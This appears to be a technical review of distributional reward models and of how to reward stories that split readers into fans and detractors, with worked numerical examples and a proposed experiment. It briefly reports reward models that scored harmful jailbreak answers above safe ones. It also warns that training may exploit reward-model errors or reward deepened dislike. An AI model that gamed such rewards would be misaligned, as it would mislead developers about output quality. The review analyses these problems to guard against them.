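$d = \hat\mu(a)-\hat\mu(b)$ is the gap between the two means, $s = \sqrt{\hat\sigma(a)^2+\hat\sigma(b)^2}$ is the standard deviation of the gap between the two draws, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Under ordinary Bradley-Terry training, a model can predict a win rate near 50% only by giving the two works similar scores. This model can also raise $\hat\sigma$, which moves the predicted win rate towards 50% even if the means are far apart.

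A bell curve has only one peak, and its mean equals its median. So if the model reproduces P's 47.1% win rate against S, it must give P the lower mean, even though P's average utility is higher.

The categorical version drops the bell curve. It fixes a set of evenly spaced utility levels $u_1 < \dots < u_n$ and learns a probability for each, so a work can have one peak near the top and another near the bottom. The loss is

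$$-\log \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \hat p(u_i \mid a)\,\hat p(u_j \mid b)\,c_{ij},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is 1 if $u_i$ is higher than $u_j$, ½ if they are equal and 0 if it is lower. Only the order of the levels enters this formula. The data therefore can't show whether the top level is slightly better than the next one or vastly better, and the even spacing is just the developer's assumption.

To measure how much of the variation in utility comes from the works themselves, Siththaranjan and colleagues use

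$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma(a)^2]}.$$

The numerator is the variance between works, and the extra term in the denominator is the average variance around each work's mean. An $r^2$ of 1 means the work alone determines its utility. The remaining share of the variance, $1-r^2$, comes from factors missing from the model's input, such as who is judging.

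This was tested on chatbot answers. Raters had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and the model's training data did not include which criterion they had used for each pair.

| Training data | $r^2$, mean-and-variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the two lowered $r^2$ in both versions, so the measure responds to hidden disagreement. But the versions give quite different values on the same data, so the 0.53 depends on the version used as well as on the raters.

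$r^2$ is also an average over the whole dataset, so a low value can come from a few very divisive works or from mild disagreement about all of them. In the paper's artificial test, with items numbered from 0 to 1, only the top fifth of items divide readers, yet the true $r^2$ is about 0.34.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a close relative of the categorical version. A language model assigns a probability to each rating on a fixed scale, and training on pairs raises

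$$P(a \succ b) = \sum_{s} p_a(s) \sum_{t<s} p_b(t)$$

for the preferred answer $a$. The paper argues that a distribution with several peaks can capture disagreement among annotators. However, this formula gives no credit for ties, so it can produce peaks where there are no camps. Suppose every reader is indifferent between two stories and picks one by tossing a coin. If the model gives both stories a certain 5, it predicts that neither can ever win, and the loss is infinite. If it gives one story a certain 5 and the other an even mix of 4 and 6, it predicts the 50-50 split perfectly. An optional training step uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to tie the ratings to absolute quality, which should limit this problem but doesn't supply the missing information about readers.

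### Fitting a distribution to ratings

Ratings give a model more information. Quantile regression, an established statistical method, predicts a chosen percentile of the ratings instead of their average. For a percentile $\tau$, a rating $y$ and a prediction $q$, the loss is $\tau(y-q)$ if the rating is above the prediction and $(1-\tau)(q-y)$ if it is below. At $\tau = 0.8$, the loss for predicting too low is four times the loss for predicting too high by the same amount.

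Suppose four readers give P a 9 and six give it a 2. A model that minimises squared error predicts 4.8, a rating nobody gave. With quantile loss at $\tau = 0.8$, the total loss is 22.4 for predicting 2 and 8.4 for predicting 9, so the model learns 9. At $\tau = 0.5$ it learns 2. Predictions at several values of $\tau$ together show the rough shape of the distribution.

Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, built a chatbot reward model that predicts evenly spaced percentiles for attributes such as helpfulness, then combines the attributes with learned weights. Combining percentiles is risky for fiction, because adding the 80th percentile for prose to the 80th percentile for plot gives the right total only if the readers who rate the prose highly also rate the plot highly. The method also needs each reader's own rating, since averaging removes the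 spread between readers.

In a study of why annotators disagree, Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can identify divisive pairs of chatbot answers. They used two datasets with several human judgments per pair. The scores below are roughly the chance that a model ranks a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random other pair, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
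|---|---|---|
| Single score | 0.40–0.49 | 0.48–0.49 |
| Mean and variance, trained on choices | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, trained on graded preferences | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Probability of each rating | not tested | 0.65 |

The model trained on choices, which used the loss from Siththaranjan and colleagues, was also much worse at predicting which answer people preferred. Its accuracy on MultiPref was 53%, compared with 66% for the graded version. The graded version learns from every annotator's judgment, including ties and whether a preference was slight or strong. It also takes into account that someone who likes one answer will probably like a similar one.

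Even 0.65 is weak for a developer who wants to find polarizing stories. Performance on fiction might be better or worse, since aesthetic taste played a part in only 14% to 22% of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues classified.

### Two camps or indifference

Suppose 1,000 anonymous readers each compare Story A with Story B once, and each story wins 500 times. Half the readers might love A and hate B while the other half feel the opposite. Or all 1,000 might find the stories equally good and pick one at random because the form makes them choose. The developer sees the same 500 votes for each story in both cases, and collecting a million more votes of the same kind wouldn't show which case is true.

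Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much such data leave open. They give each reader a leaning between −1 (always picks B) and +1 (always picks A). The average leaning is $\mu$, and its variance between readers is $\tau$, which measures lasting disagreement. A third quantity, $\alpha$, is how often readers have no preference and the form forces them to toss a coin. Anonymous choices determine $\mu$ and nothing else. Any values of the other two are possible as long as

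$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu| \quad\text{and}\quad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

With a 50-50 split, $\mu$ is 0, so $\tau$ can be anything from 0 to 1. Two fixed camps give $\tau = 1$, and universal indifference gives $\alpha = 1$ and $\tau = 0$.

Asking the same reader twice makes it possible to calculate $\tau$. Two different readers disagree more often than one reader changes their choice, and the gap between those rates is exactly $\tau/2$. For P and S, two random readers make different choices 49.8% of the time, but one reader changes their choice only 12.8% of the time. The gap is 37 percentage points, so $\tau$ is 0.74. If the split were all noise, both rates would be 49.8%.

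Adding a "no preference" button measures $\alpha$ directly. Saravanan and colleagues used simulations to test whether a developer could tell when to average out noise, when to personalise and when to ask for more information. With 512 anonymous choices per pair, the developer did little better than guessing. With up to 64 repeats and up to 64 answers that allowed "no preference", the developer reliably made the right decision.

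Memory can also distort the results of this method, because an indifferent reader who remembers and repeats an arbitrary first choice will appear to have a real preference. Two readers may also keep disagreeing because they understood the instructions differently, rather than because their tastes differ.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that no method from a broad class, which includes most practical ones, can reliably estimate the variance in readers' preferences from anonymous choices. Distributional preference learning belongs to this class, so its estimates of spread depend on its assumptions about how opinion is distributed. Linking pairs of choices by the same person overcomes this limit, even when nothing else is known about that person.

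Their formula uses the slope of the logistic curve at the average to convert the variance in readers' chances of choosing a work into variance in utility. This approximation works poorly when opinions are extreme. For P and S it gives a standard deviation of 2.4 instead of the true 3.9, because fans already choose P almost every time. Linked choices are therefore better at detecting a split than at measuring its size. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes other work that recommends three-way or other richer feedback when groups of readers differ.

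### What a third story adds

Comparisons with other stories can help, but only with extra assumptions. S beats Story R, the strong rival, only 4.7% of the time. If P were an ordinary story slightly weaker than S, it would beat R about 4% of the time, but it actually beats R 38.5% of the time.

A mean-and-variance model can match all three win rates exactly. If the standard deviations of S and R are both set to 1, the fit is:

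| Story | Fitted mean | Fitted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 1 |
| R | 2.4 | 1 |
| P | −0.8 | 10.8 |

The model correctly identifies P as unusual, but it still puts P's mean below S's. It also overestimates P's spread, which should be about 3 on this scale. A bell curve poorly describes opinions that are split into two camps.

Whatever curve is chosen, comparisons with Story R can show that verdicts on P vary much more than verdicts on S, but not whether they vary between readers or within each one. Suppose all readers are alike, but each values P at +6 on 40% of days and −2 on the rest, depending on their mood. All three win rates would stay the same, and Pukdee and colleagues identify these win rates as the basic information in comparison data, however people arrived at their choices.

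Even that requires assuming that P has the same distribution of utilities in every comparison. Saravanan and colleagues make no assumption about how choices on different pairs relate, so in their framework a third story adds no information.

### Which readers like which stories

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*: a separate distribution for each item doesn't record whether the people who like one item also like another.

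Suppose Story Q has the same distribution as P, with +6 from 40% of readers and −2 from the rest, and a magazine publishes both. If the two stories have the same fans, 40% of readers get a total of +12 and 60% get −4. If no reader is a fan of both, 80% get +4 and 20% get −4. The average is 2.4 either way, but most subscribers regret reading the issue in the first case, and most are glad they read it in the second. A distributional reward model would give P and Q identical outputs in both cases.

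Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that this doesn't matter when a developer scores single responses, but it does matter for sequences, where the same person experiences several outputs. They instead learn a set of complete reward functions, each of which could belong to one group of people. The method shuffles the recorded choices and goes through them in order, keeping only the candidate functions that predict each choice correctly. If none does, it keeps all the remaining candidates. Different shuffles favour different groups, so the method can retain functions for conflicting tastes. The supporting proof assumes that choices contain no noise, which is a strong assumption for fiction, since a careless click can look like evidence of another taste.

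### Disagreement is not model uncertainty

*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares reward models that developers call "uncertainty-aware", finds that most of them estimate the uncertainty that comes from having too little training data. This is different from the spread of opinion. The most common method is an ensemble, in which the developer trains several copies of the reward model, for example from different random starting points, and takes the standard deviation of their scores for each output.

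With enough data on P and S, every copy of a pooled model would score P 0.12 below S, so the ensemble would show almost no uncertainty about P even though its readers remained sharply split. Conversely, the copies' scores might vary widely for a story in a style absent from their training data, even if every reader would love it.

Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if it comes from scarce data and aleatoric if it would remain even with unlimited data. Distributional preference learning targets the aleatoric kind, so *RewardUQ* puts it in a separate category. The two kinds are easy to confuse, as in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, which treats a wide distribution as a sign of low model confidence and one with several peaks as a sign that annotators disagree.

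A developer looking for polarizing stories needs to estimate both how much readers disagree about a story and how uncertain the model is about that disagreement. One way is to train several distributional models and check whether they predict similar distributions of ratings for the story. If they all predict two peaks, the split is at least a stable feature of the data. If only one does, the developer should collect more ratings before acting on its prediction.

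### Timing the choice

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, so the time a choice takes helps indicate its strength. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to estimate a population's average preference from a single anonymous choice per person.

They assume that people decide according to the drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology. Evidence for one option or the other builds up over time as

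$$W_t = vt + B_t,$$

where $v$ is the reader's utility difference between the options and $B_t$ is random noise. The reader chooses when $W_t$ first reaches $+b$ or $-b$. A larger $b$ means a more cautious reader. If one ignores the timing, the chance of each choice follows the Bradley-Terry formula.

The average decision time under this model is $\tanh(bv)\,b/v$. In the running example, P's fans would take about 44% as long as other readers to decide. If the fans' utility rose from +6 to +12, P's share of choices would barely change, but the fans' decision time would halve. Decision times therefore retain information about the strength of preferences that is lost in the choices.

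The method counts each choice of one option as +1 and of the other as −1, then averages them across everyone, giving quick choices more weight. With the right weights, this average equals the average utility difference. For P and S that would be 1.2, which correctly ranks P first. The weights depend on $b$, which Echenique and colleagues estimate from the same response times. They prove that the weighted average converges to the true average utility difference as the data grow.

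In simulations, the error of a model fitted only to choices stopped shrinking, while the error of the response-time method kept falling. A second test used 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The target was the average of preferences fitted separately to each person. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the response-time estimate was about 3.6 degrees from the target's direction, versus roughly 6.5 degrees for choices alone. Both estimates were close to the target, so the practical gain in this test was small.

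The method mainly assumes that all raters are equally cautious, so a rater who is paid per item and clicks quickly would appear to have strong preferences. Stories are harder still, because people spend most of their time reading and may make up their minds before they reach the end. A developer would need to separate the decision from the reading, perhaps by timing only the final choice, though this might still miss a decision made on page one.

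The estimator also recovers the average preference rather than the spread, but response times could still help distinguish two opposed camps from indifferent readers. If half of readers valued A at 6 more than B and the other half valued B at 6 more than A, they would decide in about a third of the time that indifferent readers take. Standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times, although recording them would take almost no extra effort.

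### One model per reader

If a dataset records who made each choice, a developer can skip the anonymous distribution and model the readers themselves. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, does this with a small set of shared scoring functions, which might correspond loosely to things like a taste for dark themes or for plain prose. Each reader's reward model is a weighted sum of those functions:

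$$R_i(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik} V_k(x).$$

Here $V_k(x)$ is the score that shared function $k$ gives work $x$, and $w_{ik}$ is the weight reader $i$ gives that function. Adding a reader requires estimating only $K$ weights, and Freedman cites research in which ten comparisons were enough. The readers' models then rank candidate outputs and vote on them as a jury.

To get a distribution, the developer can skip the vote and keep the list of scores. If 40 of 100 jurors' models score P far above S and the other 60 score it lower, the list shows the split over P and which jurors are on each side. It would also show whether P and Q have the same fans. Shirali and colleagues suggest averaging personal reward models to estimate average utility, which avoids the Borda problem as long as the personal models are accurate.

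Ten comparisons can show that a reader likes P, but not how much a devoted fan likes it. The shared functions can also miss a taste that few people in the original data had. Freedman's demonstration used simulated annotators, so it doesn't show how well the method would capture real readers' tastes in fiction.

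## What changes if the reward is set by a work's most enthusiastic readers?

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. A developer who cares more about depth can summarise the same readers' utilities differently. One option is an upper-quantile reward, which is the highest utility that at least a chosen share of readers reach. At the 75th percentile that share is a quarter, and 40% of readers have a utility of +6 for Story P, so its reward is +6.

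The table compares this rule with other ways to combine readers' utilities into one reward. The first column of numbers uses the original P, which 40% of readers value at +6 and 60% at −2. The next column cuts the fans to 20%, and the last keeps 40% fans but lowers everyone else's utility to −6. Story S scores 0 on every row, so P ranks higher wherever its score is positive.

| Objective | Original P | 20% fans | Dislike at −6 |
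|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.2 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Median | −2 | −2 | −6 |
| 75th percentile | 6 | −2 | 6 |
| Average of the top quarter | 6 | 4.4 | 6 |
| Share of readers at +4 or more | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Average plus one standard deviation | 5.1 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| Average plus a quarter of the variance | 5.0 | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| Exponential utility, θ = 0.5 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Exponential utility, θ = −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −5.0 |
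| Worst-off reader | −2 | −2 | −6 |

Exponential utility, which many papers call entropic, is

$$V_\theta = \frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}_i\big[e^{\theta u_i}\big],$$

where $u_i$ is reader $i$'s utility. A positive θ gives enthusiastic readers extra weight, a negative θ gives unhappy readers extra weight, and a θ near zero gives the plain average. For a positive θ, the same quantity equals

$$\max_{q}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{i\sim q}[u_i] - \tfrac{1}{\theta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big\},$$

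where $p$ is the real audience and $q$ is an imaginary one with different proportions of each kind of reader. So the formula finds the most flattering audience for the story, then charges for how far that audience is from the real one. For P at θ = 0.5, the imaginary audience is 97% fans. At θ = −0.5 the formula looks for the least flattering audience instead, and only about 1% of it are fans.

### How big an audience does a quantile require?

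The chosen quantile determines how many fans a story needs for their ratings to set its reward. The 75th percentile requires at least 25% of readers to be fans, and the 90th requires at least 10%. With 40%, P easily meets the 75th-percentile requirement. If only 20% of readers were fans, its reward at that percentile would drop to −2, below S's.

The minimum share of fans doesn't depend on how much they like the story. P's average utility also overtakes S's at 25% fans, but only because of the numbers chosen. If fans valued P at only +3, P would need 40% fans to overtake S on average utility, but still 25% at the 75th percentile.

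Once a story has enough fans, its reward matches how much they value it. If P's fans valued it at +12, its reward would be 12, whereas its pooled Bradley-Terry score would hardly move. How much other readers dislike the story has no effect, so P still gets 6 when their utility falls to −6.

The sharp cut-off is awkward for training because a small error in the estimated share of fans can swing the reward by 8 points. P gets +6 with 25% fans and −2 with 24%. Averaging the top quarter of readers avoids this jump, as P would still get 5.7 with 24% fans, but it also removes the minimum audience size. If 5% of readers valued a story at +60 and the rest at −2, its top-quarter average would be 10.4.

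Exponential utility has the same weakness in a stronger form. Suppose 1% of readers value a story at +20 and everyone else is indifferent. Its average utility is 0.2, but at θ = 0.5 it scores 10.8, more than twice P's score. One rater in a hundred who exaggerates could therefore greatly inflate a story's score, but could barely move the 75th percentile.

### When deeper dislike pays

A bonus for spread and an upper quantile give similar numbers for the original P, but the numbers differ more when the readers who dislike P start to hate it.

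If the utility of 60% of readers falls from −2 to −6, P's average drops by 2.4 points and its variance rises from 15.4 to 34.6. A reward equal to the average plus a quarter of the variance then rises from 5.0 to 7.4, even though no reader likes the story any better. A generator could therefore raise this reward by adding something that most readers hate.

With a bonus of one standard deviation, the reward falls from 5.1 to 4.7, so deeper dislike still costs something. If a share $f$ of readers are fans, deeper dislike starts to pay once the bonus exceeds

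$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

standard deviations. For P this is 1.22. For a story that 60% of readers love it is only 0.82, so a bonus of one standard deviation would already reward making the other 40% more miserable. A variance bonus has no safe weight, because variance grows with the square of the gap between the two groups. However small the weight, further dislike pays once the gap is wide enough.

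Quantiles, top-share averages and exponential utility don't have this problem, because none of them can rise when a reader's utility falls. Statisticians call this property monotonicity.

The reward model can bring the problem back, though. In the mean-and-variance model that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, each work's utilities follow a bell curve, so every quantile is the mean plus a fixed number of standard deviations (0.67 for the 75th percentile, 1.28 for the 90th). If such a model learned P's true mean and standard deviation, its 90th percentile for P would be 6.22, and lowering the dislike to −6 would raise it to 6.33. A developer who meant to reward enthusiasm would also be rewarding stronger dislike. A model that predicts each quantile separately, or a probability for each rating, avoids this if it represents the two groups accurately.

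### Comparing one reader's pleasure with another's

The objectives in the table all compare readers, but in different ways. An average needs a common unit, so that one point represents the same amount of pleasure for every reader. It doesn't need a common zero, because if one reader's utilities were all 3 points too high, every story's average would rise by the same amount and the ranking wouldn't change.

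A quantile needs common levels instead. The developer must be able to tell whether one reader likes a story more than another does, but doesn't need to know by how much. Using raw ratings puts reserved readers at a disadvantage, because their ratings will rarely be in a story's top quarter.

Exponential utility requires common levels and units. Its result also depends on the size of the unit, so a value of θ means little without a fixed scale. If a developer relabels every point of utility as two points, θ = 0.5 has the effect that θ = 1 had before.

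Counting fans can require much weaker assumptions about how readers compare. A developer could count a reader as a fan if a story falls in the top tenth of everything that reader has rated. The only assumption linking readers is that each gets one vote. This method uses the same personal percentiles as Borda count, but it counts how many readers put the story near the top instead of averaging the story's percentiles. It can't distinguish a reader's favourite of the month from their favourite of a lifetime, which seems an acceptable limitation for fiction. The developer would need enough ratings from each reader to identify their top tenth.

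### From predicted opinions to a trained generator

To train with such a reward, a distributional reward model first predicts the spread of opinion about each draft. A formula then turns that spread into a single number, and an ordinary training method trains the language model to increase that number, with the usual KL penalty.

Dorka carried out the whole sequence for a chatbot, but gave extra weight to low rewards rather than high ones. He applied the function $-e^{-\lambda r}$ to each predicted percentile, averaged the results and trained the chatbot on that average. The trained model produced fewer extremely bad answers than one trained on a single-number reward. Dorka reasoned that even occasional bad answers annoy users, and that a plain average can hide some users' dislike of an answer when others find it excellent.

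Reversing the sign would favour fans, but without a logarithm the reward grows too quickly as their ratings rise. At λ = 0.5, P would get 8.3 and S would get 1. If P's fans valued it at +12, P would get about 162, and that one draft could outweigh a hundred ordinary ones in a training batch. Taking the logarithm and dividing by λ, as exponential utility does, reduces P's two rewards to 4.2 and 10.2.

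Even a well-behaved reward for fans can change the output drastically. If a generator starts by writing S and P equally often, the 75th-percentile reward raises P to 99.8% of the output at β = 1, compared with 47.1% under the pooled score. Average utility rises, but 60% of readers dislike nearly every story the generator now writes. This replaces one kind of uniformity with another, and the developer would need a much larger β to keep both stories in the output.

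The predicted distribution also has to include the fans' scores. *Z-Reward* (2026) describes an image reward model that learns a distribution of scores, but its developers drop the highest and lowest score for each picture before they compute that distribution. If five people rate a picture 5, 2, 2, 2 and 1, only the three 2s remain. Dropping the extreme scores makes sense if they are mistakes, but if the 5 came from someone who loved the picture, no later formula can recover that score.

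### What existing experiments have tested

Researchers have mostly used these formulas to avoid bad outcomes. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored chatbot answers by the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution, rather than an upper quantile. They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the same mixed data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. Using the 1st percentile of their categorical model reduced this to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

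*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses exponential utility with a negative θ to choose between several answers from a chatbot, without retraining it. The most successful version finds the answers whose cautious scores are close to the highest, then picks the one that raters disagree about least. The study used separate groups of raters to choose the answers and to evaluate them. The method raised the average human score to 8.08, from 7.56 when choosing the answer with the highest average. On the 20% of prompts with the most disagreement, the score rose from 7.62 to 8.34 and the typical standard deviation fell from 1.00 to 0.65.

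Surprisingly, a method designed to avoid disagreement gets higher average ratings than one that picks the answer with the highest estimated average. A likely reason is that these estimates are less reliable for divisive answers, as Zou and colleagues point out, so picking the highest one tends to select divisive answers that happened to get generous raters.

An upper-quantile reward would make that problem worse. If 10% of readers love a story, a random panel of five will include two or more fans about 8% of the time, which is enough to make the story look as popular as P. Since a generator can write thousands of stories, selecting those with the most enthusiastic readers could mostly pick stories whose panels happened to include several fans.

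Zou and colleagues also used a summary that subtracts two standard deviations from the average, mainly as a secondary check. It has the reverse of the flaw in a spread bonus, because a work's score can fall when its fans like it more. P scores −6.6, but it would score −10.1 if its fans' utility rose to +12.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) extends Nash learning by replacing the average win rate with a risk measure, which gives bad outcomes more weight. The main version applies this measure to the opponent's possible responses. An appendix defines a version that applies it to annotators, focusing on those who would prefer a given response least often.

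The experiments concern chatbot safety and don't test the annotator version. A response wins only if a language model acting as judge picks it and a separate scoring model gives it a lower harm score than its rival. On the hardest eighth of 100 random prompts, the best cautious model won 37% of the time, compared with 27% for an ordinary model trained with the same method, though the margins of error are wide. The cautious models' responses also varied less from one attempt to the next, which is useful in a safety assistant but less obviously useful for writing novels.

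Horwitz and colleagues note that flipping a sign in one of their formulas would produce "optimism", where training favours the groups on which the model already does best. Applied to annotators, the same change would let a work's most enthusiastic readers set its reward. They don't propose doing this, and they leave open which risk measure a developer should choose.

Caution over annotators can have a surprising effect when the data are win rates. Among the quarter of readers least favourable to it, P beats S 11.9% of the time. Among the quarter least favourable to S, who are all fans of P, S beats P only 0.25% of the time. A cautious comparison of those two figures favours P. Win rates measure each story against its rival, so caution protects the readers who would lose most from the choice. P's fans would lose 6 points by getting S, while the others would lose only 2 by getting P. (The result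 of the full game also depends on how often the opponent writes each story.)

All of these methods guard against risk from differences between raters, opponents or groups. *Risk-averse* training can also refer to risk from which response the model happens to produce, as in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026).

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained a story or image generator on an upper quantile of readers. Recent work on stories wasn't designed to do this. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) evaluates a small story model with 500 comparisons and three annotators. With three readers, the closest equivalent to a top quarter is the single highest rating, and a story that only 10% of readers love would have at least one fan among them 27% of the time. *Rewarding Creativity* uses 500 pairs in which professional screenwriters marked a single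 winner. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) judges generated stories with a model trained on Reddit votes, and reports that the stories' styles converged during training.

A first test doesn't require training a model. Researchers could take the picture ratings that Maerten and colleagues released, split the raters in half, pick pictures by the upper quantile of one half's ratings, and check whether those pictures have more enthusiasts in the other half than pictures picked by average rating do. If they don't, the apparent enthusiasm was mostly noise and there is little point in going further.

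The smallest convincing training experiment might use 500 stories, each rated by 20 readers, and record who gave each rating. With 20 readers, the fifth-highest rating reasonably estimates the 75th percentile. That rating would come from a fan 95% of the time if 40% of readers love the story, and 37% of the time if 20% do. The estimate is noisy for one story, but a reward model can learn from many similar stories.

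The researchers would fit one distributional reward model to these ratings, without assuming a bell curve, and use it to train two copies of the same generator. One copy would maximise the predicted average and the other the predicted 75th percentile. They should adjust β so that both copies finish equally far from the original generator. Otherwise the 75th-percentile copy might look more distinctive only because its larger rewards pushed it further from the original.

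New readers would then rate stories from both copies without knowing which copy wrote each one. The main outcome should be the share of stories that readers love, and some readers should rate the same stories again a month later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 35%, the researchers would need about 330 independent ratings per copy. Ratings of the same story, or by the same reader, aren't independent, so it would be safer to have 100 readers each rate ten stories from each copy.

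The quantile copy would succeed only if it produced more stories that readers love and still love a month later; a wider spread of ratings wouldn't be enough. If the reward model predicts more fans but they don't appear among the new readers, training has probably exploited the reward model's mistakes. The researchers should also report the average and the bottom quarter of ratings, since people need both to judge whether the extra fans were worth it.

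### Fans, the average reader and the worst-off reader

A reward set at an upper quantile of reader scores follows the readers who like a particular story most, whether or not they are sophisticated. They can be different people for every story, since a sentimental story's biggest fans may have no interest in an experimental one. *Calibrated Surprise* (2026), which makes a case against pooled votes, argues that readers differ in sophistication, that votes pull the target towards the average reader, and that excellent work tends to lie in the tail. If the aim is to follow expert taste, training on experts' judgments would be more direct than rewarding a story for its fans' enthusiasm.

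The better argument for giving fans' ratings more weight is that works can be matched to readers. If P reaches only the people who love it, the other 60% lose nothing, and their dislike shouldn't count against it. An upper-quantile reward makes sense for a generator whose output goes to a library, a magazine or a feed where readers choose what to read, but much less sense when one anonymous person asks for one story.

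A reward for fans can favor a story that lowers average utility. Every reader values story R at +3, but the 75th percentile ranks P above R, at 6 against 3. Exponential utility with θ = 0.5 and the average plus one standard deviation also rank P higher. If everyone gets P instead of R, 40% of readers gain 3 points and 60% lose 5, so average utility falls from 3 to 1.2. Someone who wanted the highest expected enjoyment, but didn't know which kind of reader they would be, would choose R.

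The average also protects small groups with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. If 20% of users have low incomes, a pooled model may learn to leave the grants out. A reward based on the 75th percentile could have the same effect, because at least 25% of users must value the information to raise that score. An average would keep the information in, since it helps a few students enormously and only slightly bores the rest.

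Protecting the worst-off reader is easiest to justify when a bad story can do real harm. If a bereaved child gets a cruel story, another reader's delight doesn't make up for the child's suffering. As a general rule for fiction, though, this protection is extremely restrictive, because a story that 99% of readers value at +6 and 1% at −1 would lose to S. Distress also deserves more protection than boredom, since a bored reader can stop reading, but a distressed one may have already read the part that hurt.

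A developer could reward stories for pleasing their fans and still limit harm, for example by choosing the story with the highest 75th percentile among those whose 10th percentile is at least −3. P would qualify if the readers who dislike it score it −2, but not if they score it −6. Zou and colleagues use a similar limit, a cap on the difference between a response's average and its cautious score. P's difference is 2.2 in the first case and 3.8 in the second, so a cap of 3 would have the same effect here.

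Neither limit would stop P from beating R, because the readers who dislike P do so mildly enough for it to pass both. A developer who thinks R should win has to count the readers in the middle as well, and the average is the simplest way to do that.

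## What is gained by rewarding the best of many outputs, or a varied set?

An upper-quantile reward scores a story by how its keenest readers rate it. Other training methods start with one score per story and give extra weight to the best or worst stories a generator writes. Papers describe both in terms of risk, tails and quantiles, so they are easy to confuse, but they treat Story P very differently. If the second kind uses pooled scores, most of the fans' enthusiasm for P is lost before the method compares stories.

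### The best of k drafts

Ordinary training raises the average reward of a generator's drafts. To train for the best of $k$, a developer instead raises the expected reward of the top draft in a batch:

$$J_k = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_k\sim p}\Big[\max_{j} r(y_j)\Big].$$

This is the same as a weighted average over all drafts, where a draft that outscores a fraction $q$ of the generator's output has weight $kq^{k-1}$. With $k = 8$, the best draft counts eight times as much as it would in a plain average, and a median draft counts one sixteenth as much. The approach suits mathematics, where a checker can recognise the right answer. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts.

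In the running example, the pooled score is 0 for S and −0.12 for P, so an S draft scores highest in every batch that contains one. Writing P lowers the generator's reward only when all the drafts are P. If the generator starts out writing the two equally often, then with $k = 8$ and β = 0.1 it would still write P about 48.5% of the time after training, compared with 23.5% after ordinary training. But if the developer shows readers only the top draft of eight, they will see P about once in 330 requests. The smaller drop in P also depends on all S-like stories having the same score. If scores within each kind vary by much more than 0.12, training reduces P about as much as ordinary training does.

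A developer who replaced the pooled score with average utility would get P as the best draft, since 1.2 is more than 0. That improvement would come entirely from changing the reward, because taking the best of many drafts only selects more strongly for whatever the reward already scores highly, which under a pooled score is the most widely acceptable draft.

### Risk and rank among a model's own outputs

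Some methods put the extra weight at the bottom of the distribution. Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, train language models on problems with checkable answers. They object that under GRPO a model learns nothing from a problem if it gets every attempt wrong, because all the attempts have the same score. They therefore group problems into bundles, add up the scores in each bundle, and set two cut-offs in the distribution of these totals. A total above the upper cut-off has no effect on training. Below it, training makes the model's answers less likely, more strongly as the total falls, with an extra weight $\omega$ below the lower cut-off. If the cut-offs are 2 and 4 correct answers and $\omega$ is 1, a bundle with five correct answers gets 0, one with three gets −1, and one with one gets −4.

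This is a risk-averse objective, yet it improved the best of many attempts. On mathematics, reasoning about images, and writing code, RiskPO did better than GRPO both with a single attempt and with the best of $k$ attempts. Ren and colleagues explain this through entropy, a measure of variety. In a simplified model, one training step of size $\eta$ changes the entropy by about

$$-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log p(y),\, A(y)\big),$$

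where $A(y)$ is how strongly training favours output $y$. Variety falls when training favours the outputs that the model already produces often. RiskPO stops reinforcing problems that the model can already solve, which weakens this effect.

None of this involves disagreement between people, because each answer is either right or wrong. If a developer used RiskPO on stories with a pooled score, stories like P would be among the low scorers, and training would reduce their probability more than usual.

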